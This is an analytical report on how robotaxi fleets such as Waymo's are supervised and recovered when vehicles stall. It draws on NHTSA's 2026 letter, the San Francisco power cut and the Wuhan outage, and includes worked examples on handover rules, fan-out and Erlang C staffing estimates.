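Companies have come to depend on people who do not work for them to handle their vehicles in emergencies. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) reports that a TechCrunch investigation found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of Waymo vehicles during emergencies. The shooting in Austin was one of them. In June an officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the road to a natural gas explosion at an apartment building. Six cases are few for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, but the count includes only those that journalists could document and leaves out cars that responders drove around or waited for. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) cites a Wired report that responders in San Francisco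 and Austin had told regulators that Waymo's cars freeze and delay them.

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern" over several months of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

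Morrison's letter asked developers to focus on the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It set no date for a repair, so The Next Web's headline goes too far in describing it as a demand to fix the problem by the end of that month. Morrison named no company and specified no new penalty, though he wrote that the agency would keep using its enforcement powers against developers who leave significant safety concerns unaddressed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* called the letter a "call to action".

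The letter is about how the ADS behaves and does not ask companies to station technicians near their vehicles. That priority is sensible, because nobody has to remove a car that never enters a fire scene. But software improvements will take time and will not cover every case, so someone still has to move the cars that get stuck.

San Francisco officials have argued about who should go to a stopped autonomous vehicle. A power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. At a later hearing, city official Carroll testified that police had to help clear Waymos from at least four junctions. Officers called the company or a tow truck, or moved the cars themselves. One member of Carroll's staff who phoned Waymo spent nearly an hour on hold, Futurism reported.

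Waymo's representatives talked about training responders to handle the cars. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied, "you kind of still expect our first responders to do roadside assistance", according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*. Waymo later said that it had added manual disengagement at the request of first responders and did not intend it to be the usual solution.

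An officer standing beside a blocked ambulance should be able to move the car at once, without waiting for a Waymo employee. After a power cut, though, the company can foresee that many cars will need help, and every officer who moves one is unavailable for other work. Manual controls for responders are a good last resort, but they also make it cheaper for a company to employ too few people of its own.

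### The cars towed after the fireworks

The next large test came on 4 July 2026, four days before NHTSA's letter. After fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, crowds, closed roads and heavy traffic trapped Waymo cars in northern San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of trapped cars, and one witness saw about 20. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported around a dozen, while Waymo said "several". The reports agree that tow trucks removed some of the cars but don't say how many. Some cars were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out.

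Waymo said its roadside assistance team worked with local authorities to clear the area quickly. SlashGear reports that the team dealt with some of the cars and that tow trucks later took others. Waymo did not say how long the first technician took to arrive, which is the most useful number for judging the arrangement.

The evening also exposed a weakness in relying on remote help. Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service. Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that even with communications, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. The reports of lost phone service do not show that the cars lost their connections, so the congestion alone may have stopped them.

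Technicians do not need a data link to drive a car by hand, but they have to reach it through the same traffic, so the event that strands the cars can also delay them. A follower would already be there. At the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo while human drivers slowly realised that they could go round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). A person at the wheel of each waiting robotaxi could also have driven round it. But in the parts of the Presidio where nobody could move, chase cars would only have lengthened the queue.

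Stationing technicians near a planned event before it starts avoids most of this. The date and place of the fireworks were known in advance, unlike those of the power cut in December, so a few people stationed nearby could have reached the cars on foot or by bicycle despite the jam.

### What a follower costs

Electrek argues that a chase car for every robotaxi "defeats the entire purpose of autonomy" and cannot work at scale. The staffing numbers support this for a permanent service. A robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day needs two followers working eight-hour shifts, or four if each chase car carries a driver and a watcher. An ordinary taxi with the same hours needs two drivers and no second car. Following the 200 or so unsupervised Teslas at all times would put at least 200 employees and 200 more cars on the road, increasing congestion and the risk of crashes.

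When a company first tests its cars without safety monitors, it wants to learn how they behave with nobody aboard who can correct them. A monitor with a foot near the brake will sometimes intervene before the ADS can solve a problem, leaving the company unsure what would have happened. A follower is less able to intervene early, which makes the test more realistic but also more dangerous. The company should therefore have good evidence from monitored driving before it starts.

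Suppose ten robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day for 30 days with followers, for a total of 45,000 miles, and no follower needs to stop one. If the need to stop a car arises independently and at a constant rate, the company can be 95% confident that it arises less than about once every 15,000 miles, because the upper limit on the rate after zero events is roughly three divided by the distance. Such a trial is useful for finding common faults, such as cars that freeze at a certain type of junction, but it includes far too little driving to judge the risk of a fatal crash. The result also applies only to the streets, weather and software in the trial.

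Extending the trial soon becomes poor value. To lower the limit to one incident every 150,000 miles, the same ten cars would have to run for 300 days without one, and their followers would have less and less to do. A company could instead end routine following after the first weeks, bring followers back for a new city or a major software change, and spend the savings on technicians who each cover a district.

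## How an incident passes between the roles

A technician who covers a whole district may need ten minutes or more to reach a stopped car. Until then, the car stays where its fallback system stopped it, so the first decision in many incidents is automated.

### Choosing where to stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for light vehicles, distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. The simplest stop is a straight stop, in which the vehicle only brakes. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane.

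The ADS chooses a minimal risk manoeuvre according to the traffic and the vehicle's condition. For example, a car that has lost its steering can only brake, and one that cannot detect traffic on its right should not cross a lane to reach the shoulder. ISO calls for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, and accepts that the vehicle may break a traffic rule to achieve it. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically. A temporary stop inside the ODD doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car that stops to request guidance about traffic cones may resume driving automatically.

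Continuing to drive is sometimes safer than stopping. Uncrewed Systems' *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres* describes British guidance on weighing the risk of the manoeuvre together with the risk where the vehicle ends up. If a core system fails on a motorway, for example, the vehicle might pull over or continue at a lower speed.

The time until somebody moves the vehicle also matters, because a car stopped in a live lane remains a hazard until then. Suppose the total risk is the risk of the manoeuvre plus a risk for each hour the vehicle stays where it stopped. The points in this table are invented.

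| Choice | Risk of the manoeuvre | Risk per hour at the stopping place | Total if moved after 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Pull onto the shoulder | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 5 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

With these numbers, stopping in lane is the best option if help is ten minutes away, but by far the worst if help takes two hours. The ADS cannot work out the waiting time from its sensors, but the control room could keep sending it estimates.

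### When the link drops

The ADS keeps driving during remote assistance, which is also the position in the proposed UN guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Losing the link therefore need not be dangerous. If the link drops, a car waiting for an answer can keep waiting, and one halfway along a suggested path can finish it or stop, provided the path lies inside its ODD.

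An operator's answer that arrives late may cause more trouble than one that never arrives. If an operator approves a manoeuvre just before the link fails, the network might deliver the approval 40 seconds later. The ADS can check again for obstacles but, as with the school bus in Austin, it may be unable to check the operator's judgement. Each answer should therefore expire after a few seconds.

When the link drops during remote driving, the vehicle has to detect that commands have stopped arriving and stop by itself. Brettin and colleagues review several ways to do this. One is the "free corridor", in which the remote driver proceeds only while the space ahead needed for braking is clear. This protects whatever is in front of the car, but a driver following too closely could still hit it from behind. Another is to let a lane-keeping assistant bring the car to a halt, but such assistants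 need a human supervisor, who is no longer available once the link is lost.

BSI, the British standards body, asked in the 2023 edition of *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* that vehicles have enough self-driving ability on board to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails. It described stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios", as quoted by Brettin and colleagues. BSI withdrew that edition in September 2024 and has since issued a second.

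When the link returns, the remote driver should have to request control again, as at the start of any takeover. If control went straight back to the driver, the car could start moving while somebody was walking in front of it.

### Where remote operation is permissible

Companies mostly decide where to use remote driving by measuring the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues think this is the wrong basis for a safety case. A company can use several networks at once, but it does not control the masts or the number of other people using them, so it cannot guarantee a connection. The vehicle must therefore be safe when the connection fails.

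They then argue that the ADS is a poor backup if the link fails. It can stop the vehicle safely inside its ODD, where it should rarely need a remote operator. It needs the operator outside its ODD, but may be unable to stop safely there, as in their roadworks example. They therefore want remote operation limited to situations where the vehicle can stop safely without the link, using a separate onboard stopping system where the ADS cannot do this.

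The worked example is a motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The ADS can drive on it in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator can take over in rain because the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Neither arrangement covers snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer, when snow is very unlikely, and refuse it in winter. Under a rule based on network quality, the same vehicle could drive through a snowstorm as long as the signal was strong.

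The proposal requires an ability that engineers can test, since nobody can give the guarantee it replaces. This is still demanding, because a system that can find a safe place to stop in heavy rain must detect its surroundings through the rain, and Brettin and colleagues concede that it would itself be a Level 4 system. The proposal also departs from ISO's approach, in which the manoeuvre is a function of the ADS and not of a separate system. The paper is a preprint with no test of such a system, and one of its authors works for Vay.

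Their claim that an ADS needs little help inside its ODD is too strong. A car stuck behind a parked lorry may recognise everything around it and be able to stop, and lack only permission to cross the centre line. Its ADS already meets their condition without extra hardware. The new system matters most for remote driving, and for advice that takes a vehicle into conditions its ADS cannot handle.

Brettin and colleagues leave open whether a remote operator may exceed the limit to get somebody out of immediate danger or during a natural disaster. Their criterion also concerns crash risk much more than what the vehicle will obstruct once it has stopped.

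### When the stop is the danger

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examines that second problem. It sorts 11 incidents by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. The accounts come from news reports, city filings and a 2024 California State Assembly hearing, which supplied five of them.

In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, where they bunched together in the traffic lanes of narrow streets and could not clear the road. The city's transport agency also reported that robotaxis had blocked fire stations and had repeatedly made unplanned stops that held up buses and light rail. In Austin, several cars pulled over during severe weather, as their designers intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A Waymo car also blocked an ambulance after the shooting in Austin, and a delivery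 robot held up a fire engine in Hollywood.

North Beach, unlike the other cases, shows the combined effect of several cars stopping. A fallback designed around a single car could reasonably let it stop in a lane, since that may be only a minor nuisance, but ten cars doing so in the same few streets can close them. Control room staff can see all ten, so they are better placed than any one ADS to prevent this.

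Stopping was the mistake in only some of the 11 cases. In others, cars drove through emergency scenes, and one drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. The paper also gives two accounts of a crash in which a driverless car injured a pedestrian whom a human driver had already hit. The text attributes the injury to a sudden stop that pinned the pedestrian under a tyre, but the table describes the car dragging the pedestrian. Dragging requires movement, so at least part of the harm came from the car moving. In another case, from 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had no headlights on. It moved forward when the officer walked away, then stopped again.

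Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to recognise people with authority and follow their instructions. They cite a system that correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. This could help at an emergency scene where an officer is waving cars on, but it would have done little in North Beach, where the cars could not move at all.

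The paper does not count the stops that harmed nobody, and Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their list is a small sample. The paper shows that a cautious stop can obstruct an emergency service, but not how often this happens or whether vehicles that stopped less readily would do more harm.

### A blocked fire station, minute by minute

The following incident and its times are invented. An empty driverless taxi stops across the exit of a fire station. The company employs a remote monitor, an instructing operator who may also drive the car remotely at walking pace, and a technician four minutes away.

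| Clock | What happens | Who holds control | What is passed on | What could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A front sensor fails and the car stops in its lane, across the exit | ADS | A fault code and position, to the control room | The fact that this is a fire station |
| 0:40 | The monitor opens the video, sees the station doors and alerts the operator | ADS | The car's number, its location and the urgency | The urgency, if the alert reads only "stationary vehicle" |
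| 1:20 | The operator suggests a path 15 metres forward, and the ADS rejects it | ADS | The rejection and the reason for it | The reason, in which case the operator may send the same path again |
| 2:00 | The operator takes control and drives slowly forward | Operator | Control of the car, after a check of the link | Anything the ADS had detected but the screen does not show |
| 2:10 | The link drops with the car half clear of the exit | Nobody for a moment, then the car's fallback | Nothing | The operator's last command, and the car's exact position |
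| 2:40 | The operator phones the technician | The car's fallback, holding the brakes | The location, the fault and the unfinished move | A warning that the car may accept remote commands again |
| 6:40 | The technician arrives, locks out remote commands and gets in | Technician | Control of the car, confirmed by phone | The confirmation, if the phone network is also down |
| 7:40 | The technician parks the car clear of the exit | Technician | A report that the exit is clear | The fault itself, if nobody takes the car out of service |

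The exit is blocked for more than seven minutes, four of which the technician spends travelling. If the monitor had called the technician at 0:50 without waiting for the remote attempts, the car would have been clear at 5:50. The technician would then make an unnecessary journey whenever advice works, but outside a fire station that is well worth accepting. The monitor should also phone the station at once, because the crew may have another way out.

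Whether the operator should have driven the car at all is debatable. Brettin and colleagues do not accept braking without analysing the surroundings as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a car with a failed front sensor may be unable to do anything better. Under their proposal, the company might have had to rule out the takeover. An exception for low speeds seems reasonable, because such a stop is unlikely to hurt anyone at walking pace with the road ahead visible on camera. The operator should still choose a move that would not make the situation at the exit worse if the link dropped halfway.

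### Rules for commands and handovers

The example needs four rules. They come from working through it and are not taken from any standard.

1. One person or system controls the car's movement at a time.
2. Anyone in any role may order a stop.
3. Only a named role may release the car from a stop.
4. Whoever receives a handover acknowledges it, and the sender remains responsible until then.

The single-controller rule could be broken at 6:40 if the link returns just as the technician opens the door and the operator, seeing a live picture again, presses the accelerator. A phone call might prevent this, but the car should not depend on one. It could number every transfer of control and obey only commands that carry the latest number. If the operator drove under number 7 and the technician took over under number 8, the car would ignore the operator's commands when the link came back.

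The rule should apply to steering and accelerating, but not to automatic emergency braking. ISO specifies that collision avoidance runs independently of a minimal risk manoeuvre and in parallel with it. Emergency braking should likewise stay on when a person takes control.

The French Ministry for Transportation's non-binding paper *Automated road transport systems* (2024) warns that two people who share closely related tasks on one vehicle during a hazard may make inconsistent decisions. According to the paper, the risk is much lower when two operators each look after a different vehicle. By this reasoning, the monitor should stop adjusting the cameras and suggesting moves once the operator has accepted the incident.

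Letting anyone order a stop can leave the car in the wrong place. If the monitor sees the station's warning lights at 2:05 and orders an immediate stop, the car halts across the exit again when it should have finished the move. Two commands would be safer than one, with "stop now" reserved for when a person is about to be hit and "stop at the next suitable place" used for everything else. French draft rules for urban shuttles already include a similar delay. When a passenger asks to stop between stations, the shuttle halts as soon as it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and after 30 seconds at most. If one person orders "stop now" and another orders the car to proceed, the car should stop, regardless of seniority, because the person who wants to proceed can explain why a few seconds later.

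This rule does not fit well with industry practice on remote assistance. Under SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), as described in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the vehicle remains fully responsible for safe operation, and assistants are not supposed to notice danger and intervene. A company could still give its assistants a stop button, but it should not rely on them in its safety case, because nobody has asked them to watch for danger.

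Releasing a stop should be more restricted than ordering one. Under EU rules, as the French ministry summarises them, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone, so the vehicle's checks alone can be enough. If the taxi's sensor recovers at 6:35, while the technician is walking round the front of the car, the checks could pass and the car could pull away. In 2022, the car without headlights similarly moved off before the officer had finished with it.

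The right to release a stopped car has to pass to whoever takes control of it, including a technician who takes the wheel. If only the operator could release the car, the technician would be unable to move it when the link failed. If somebody else ordered the stop, that person should agree before the car moves, since they may have stopped it so they could stand in front of it. The rule should cover minimal risk conditions and stops that a person has ordered, but not ordinary pauses, or the control room would have to approve every restart after a wait at a set of cones.

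Acknowledgement is simple when two people are talking. The technician repeats the important facts ("car 12, blocking the fire station, front sensor failed, I have control"), and the operator can tell at once if the technician has missed the urgency. It is harder over an unreliable link because the acknowledgement can be lost. The technician then believes the handover is complete while the operator still feels responsible. If the car stays stationary until both sides have confirmed, a lost acknowledgement causes a delay rather than a hazard.

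An acknowledgement must also only confirm that the operator has seen the request. In the French draft rules, the passenger's request stays active until the operator acknowledges it, and an acknowledgement before the shuttle stops cancels the automatic stop. An operator who only means "I have seen this" could therefore keep the shuttle moving. Separate buttons for acknowledging a request and cancelling it would prevent this.

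At 2:10 the link drops and the car takes over without anyone's agreement, so no rule about acknowledgement can cover that handover. The fallback therefore has to be ready throughout a remote drive. This is the strongest reason to accept the principle behind Brettin and colleagues' proposal, even if their separate stopping system proves unnecessary.

Published guidance covers parts of this sequence. *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887) covers only testing and advanced trials. BSI's public summary of it contains no rule on conflicting commands or on who may release a stop, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the four rules. According to AI Standards Hub, a related British guide, PAS 1884, includes handover points and abort criteria in the training of safety operators who are in the vehicle or within sight of it. The AVSC practice sets out a three-part process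 of collecting data from the vehicle, triggering a request and responding to it. This process covers the exchange at 1:20 but not the call to the technician.

An ISO standard (2025) for low-speed automated vehicles includes requirements for logging remote support. If the log also recorded the number of each transfer of control, an investigator could tell who was in charge at 2:10 without relying on anyone's memory.

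## How many vehicles one person can supervise

In the fire-station example, the operator gave one car their full attention for about two minutes. Any other car that needed help in that time would have had to wait or be passed to a colleague. The number of vehicles one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long it takes to help them and how long they can safely wait.

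### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can keep working. The usual formula is

fan-out = time a vehicle runs unaided ÷ time per intervention + 1.

If a car asks for help every two hours and each request takes a minute, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 1 + 1 = 121. After helping one car, the operator has two hours before it asks again, which is enough time to help 120 others.

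This works only if the requests arrive evenly spaced. Two requests may arrive in the same second and then none for five minutes, and the operator cannot work ahead in the quiet minutes. If requests come at random and some take longer than others, an operator with 121 cars will have about nine of them stopped at any moment, and a car will wait more than eight minutes on average for one minute of help.

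The time per intervention must also include the time the operator needs to understand the scene. In the off-road trials, this took about 29 seconds even when the request included a reason. Adding 29 seconds to a one-minute intervention reduces the fan-out from 121 to about 82.

The formula does not apply to a remote monitor who watches continuously, because those vehicles always need attention. The number of vehicles such a monitor can supervise is limited by how soon they can return to each feed. With nine feeds and ten seconds for each, every car goes unwatched for 80 seconds at a time, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 30 mph. One person can realistically supervise dozens of vehicles only if they wait for requests instead of watching continuously.

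### The queue

Telephone companies had the same problem with callers and operators. In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula, now called Erlang C, for the probability that a caller finds every operator busy. Goodall (2020) applied it to driverless fleets in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*.

The load, a, is the number of requests per hour divided by the number one operator can clear in an hour. With m operators on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

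P = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + B), where B = (aᵐ ÷ m!) × m ÷ (m − a).

The mean wait over all requests is P × time per request ÷ (m − a).

Suppose 100 vehicles each make one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute on average. That is 50 requests an hour, and one operator can handle 60 an hour, so the load is 0.83. With three operators, B is 0.134 and the other terms add up to 2.181, so P is 0.134 ÷ 2.315, or about 6%. The table gives the results for one to four operators.

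| Operators | Vehicles per operator | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Mean wait, only those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83% | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 50 | 25% | 12.6 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 3 | 33 | 6% | 1.6 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 4 | 25 | 1% | 0.2 seconds | 19 seconds |

With one operator, the fleet is within the fan-out of 121, but five in six requests have to wait. Three operators can answer 94% of requests at once, which brings the mean wait across all requests down to 1.6 seconds. The other 6% still wait 28 seconds on average, which is harmless in a car park but may not be in the middle of a junction.

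Keeping waits short means each of the three operators is busy only 28% of the time. Idle time is less of a problem for them than for a monitor, who has to stay vigilant through quiet periods.

Larger fleets need proportionally less spare operator capacity. With 1,000 vehicles and the same rate of requests per vehicle, 14 operators, or one per 71 vehicles, are enough to keep the share of requests that wait at about 5%. A company can therefore double its supervision ratio by growing, without improving its vehicles.

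### When every vehicle asks at once

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. A storm or a power cut breaks both assumptions.

Suppose each running vehicle in the same fleet starts to request help every ten minutes. Three operators can handle 180 requests an hour, and each running vehicle makes six, so the operators can keep only 30 vehicles running. Of the 70 stopped vehicles, operators are helping three, and the other 67 wait about 22 minutes. The formula can't be used here because the load is greater than the number of operators. The queue stops growing only because stopped vehicles make no new requests.

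Doubling the staff to six would keep 60 vehicles running, as would changing the software so that each vehicle sends a request every 20 minutes instead of every ten.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they may send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many cars sent requests at about the same time, and the agents fell behind.

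Waymo (2026) later gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side, based on emergency calls, fire department records and reports from bus and tram staff. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Waymo | Emergency services |
|---|---|---|
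| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are dark, but the cars have little trouble with them | |
| 2:20 p.m. | A car blocks traffic at the burning substation | Firefighters move the car to let more crews in |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise far above the usual number | |
| 5:28 p.m. | | Staff call about a car blocking an ambulance |
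| 5:43 p.m. | | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Suspends its ride service | Staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Cars park or return to their depots | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car, and in over 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both refer to some 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars.

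People had to retrieve the other 60 or so cars. Waymo knew of two that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, and they believe many more went unrecorded.

The hotline was a second queue, and it failed at the same time as the first. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

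It is unclear why the requests overwhelmed Waymo's agents. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between noon and 6 p.m., and each had prompted a one-minute request, about 20 agents could have handled the average load. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty two months later. The load was certainly above average at the peak after 5 p.m., around sunset, and a dark, crowded junction may take much longer than a minute to assess. Other cities also needed agents that Saturday evening, and perhaps few of those on duty had the right certificate. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or agents.

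Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The times in the table support this view. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged, and by then the cars were spread across a city full of dark junctions. Suspending the service stops new trips, but every car still has to park or return to its depot.

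### More staff or fewer requests

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that remote staff are there for when the system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures.

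Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. KQED reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added.

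Reducing confirmation requests is cheaper than keeping a reserve of trained agents who are idle for most of the year, but it also removes a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution in its early days. With fewer requests, the cars' software must make more decisions without confirmation at junctions where it would previously have requested it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can do this, but agents may have confirmed many of them. The change also doesn't help with a surge that has a different cause, such as an earthquake, so Cummings's argument for a reserve still applies.

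### Wuhan

A reserve of remote operators may be useless if the cars cannot move. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and traffic and transport officials responded with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

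The outage stranded some passengers for hours. Nobody reported injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

"System failure" is too vague to establish whether remote staff could still connect to the cars. If they could not, the recovery time depended on how many technicians were nearby. Suppose each car takes a technician 20 minutes, including travel. A hundred cars would then take about 33 hours of work, which 20 technicians could finish in an hour and 40 minutes. A company that plans for one breakdown at a time might have two or three technicians on duty.

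The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

### Why 43 to 1 is not a workload

On 17 February 2026 Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any one time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Filling those 70 posts around the clock takes almost 300 people working 40-hour weeks. KQED mistakenly describes the 70 as everyone Waymo employs in the role.

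Each agent answers requests from a shared pool rather than looking after 43 particular cars. Some of the 3,000 cars are charging or parked at any moment, and the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision.

Waymo's cars cover over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping seventy agents on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about one hour for every 340 miles or 34 rides. If the agents did nothing but answer one-minute requests, the cars would be requesting help about every six miles. If the agents spent 1% of their time on such requests, it would be every 570 miles. The ratio of staff hours to miles is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to measure how much the cars depend on people.

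The ratio may also be out of date. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis. With 70 agents, the ratio would now be about 57 to 1, but Waymo may have hired more. SFCTA lists the ratio among the details that Waymo's representatives declined to disclose at the March hearing, even though the company had published both numbers in the ratio two weeks earlier.

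### Goodall's estimate from 2020

Goodall estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if all its driving were automated. Goodall first estimated from traffic surveys that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday. The target was for the chance of a vehicle needing help when no operator is free to be no greater than the chance of a human driver suddenly falling ill, which Goodall estimated from airline pilots' medical records at 2.3 in ten million per hour. Goodall then used Erlang's formula to calculate the number of operators needed for each 12-hour shift, and doubled the total to allow for days off.

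Nobody outside the companies knew how often a vehicle would request help, so Goodall used the rate at which test cars in California had switched out of automated mode, while acknowledging that the two rates are not the same.

| Hours between requests | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 million | 7.2 million | 14.4 million |
| 44 (Waymo's test cars, 2017) | 34,000 | 166,000 | 331,000 |
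| 397 (Waymo's test cars, 2018) | 4,100 | 19,100 | 37,500 |

About 4.4 million people in the United States worked as drivers at the time. At the 2018 request rate, a remote workforce less than 1% as large could replace them. If every vehicle made a five-minute request every hour, the country would need more remote operators than it had professional drivers. The strictness of the target matters much less than the request rate. In one test, Goodall made the target ten million times stricter and needed only 6.3% more operators.

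Waymo's current staffing suggests that the 2018 disengagement rate is a poor predictor of how often vehicles request help. At one request per 397 hours, 3,000 vehicles would make fewer than eight requests an hour, and eight agents could meet Goodall's target even if each request took ten minutes. Waymo has about 70 agents. Some of them have other duties and some must be in reserve, but the most likely explanation is that Waymo's cars request help much more often than test cars disengaged in 2018, partly because they also do so as a precaution.

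Goodall also tested an emergency in which an attack on a city puts a million extra vehicles on the road at the busiest hour. During the night shift, 57% of requests would have to wait, and the mean wait across all requests would be eight seconds. Goodall describes this as the mean for queued vehicles only, but by the formula used, those vehicles would wait about 14 seconds. These short waits should not be reassuring, because Goodall assumed that each vehicle would keep requesting help at its normal rate. In the San Francisco power cut, requests could rise without any more cars on the road, because each car needed help more often.

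### Splitting the control room

Somebody also has to manage the queue. Wolf and colleagues assign this job to a fleet manager rather than the remote operator, following Dix and colleagues' argument that nobody can do both jobs at once.

Besides planning routes and passing driving problems to an operator, the manager tracks battery charge and error messages, answers emergency calls from inside or outside a vehicle, and prioritizes requests for help. General questions from passengers can go to the manager or to a separate customer service team. The manager and operator share a few powers. For example, either should be able to open the doors in an evacuation.

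Wolf and colleagues compiled these tasks from earlier papers and from meetings with experts, including people who run automated fleets. They did not test the design in a working control room, so they give no figure for how many vehicles a fleet manager can oversee. Adding a manager does lower the number of vehicles per person on duty. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles and three operators, it falls from 33 to 25.

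The manager is most useful in a surge. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, a car that blocks an ambulance waits 22 minutes like the others. Putting that car first clears the ambulance's path sooner, though it does not shorten the average wait. Some cars also have to move before others can. During the power cut, robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each vehicle separately, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. An operator who sees only one car's cameras could approve a manoeuvre into a space that another robotaxi is about to fill. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

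In a small fleet, one person could work as both monitor and instructing operator for most of the day. If twenty vehicles each make a one-minute request every two hours, answering them takes only ten minutes an hour. This arrangement fails when a second incident starts during the first, so a company that uses it should have somebody on call to take over one of the jobs.

### The numbers companies keep private

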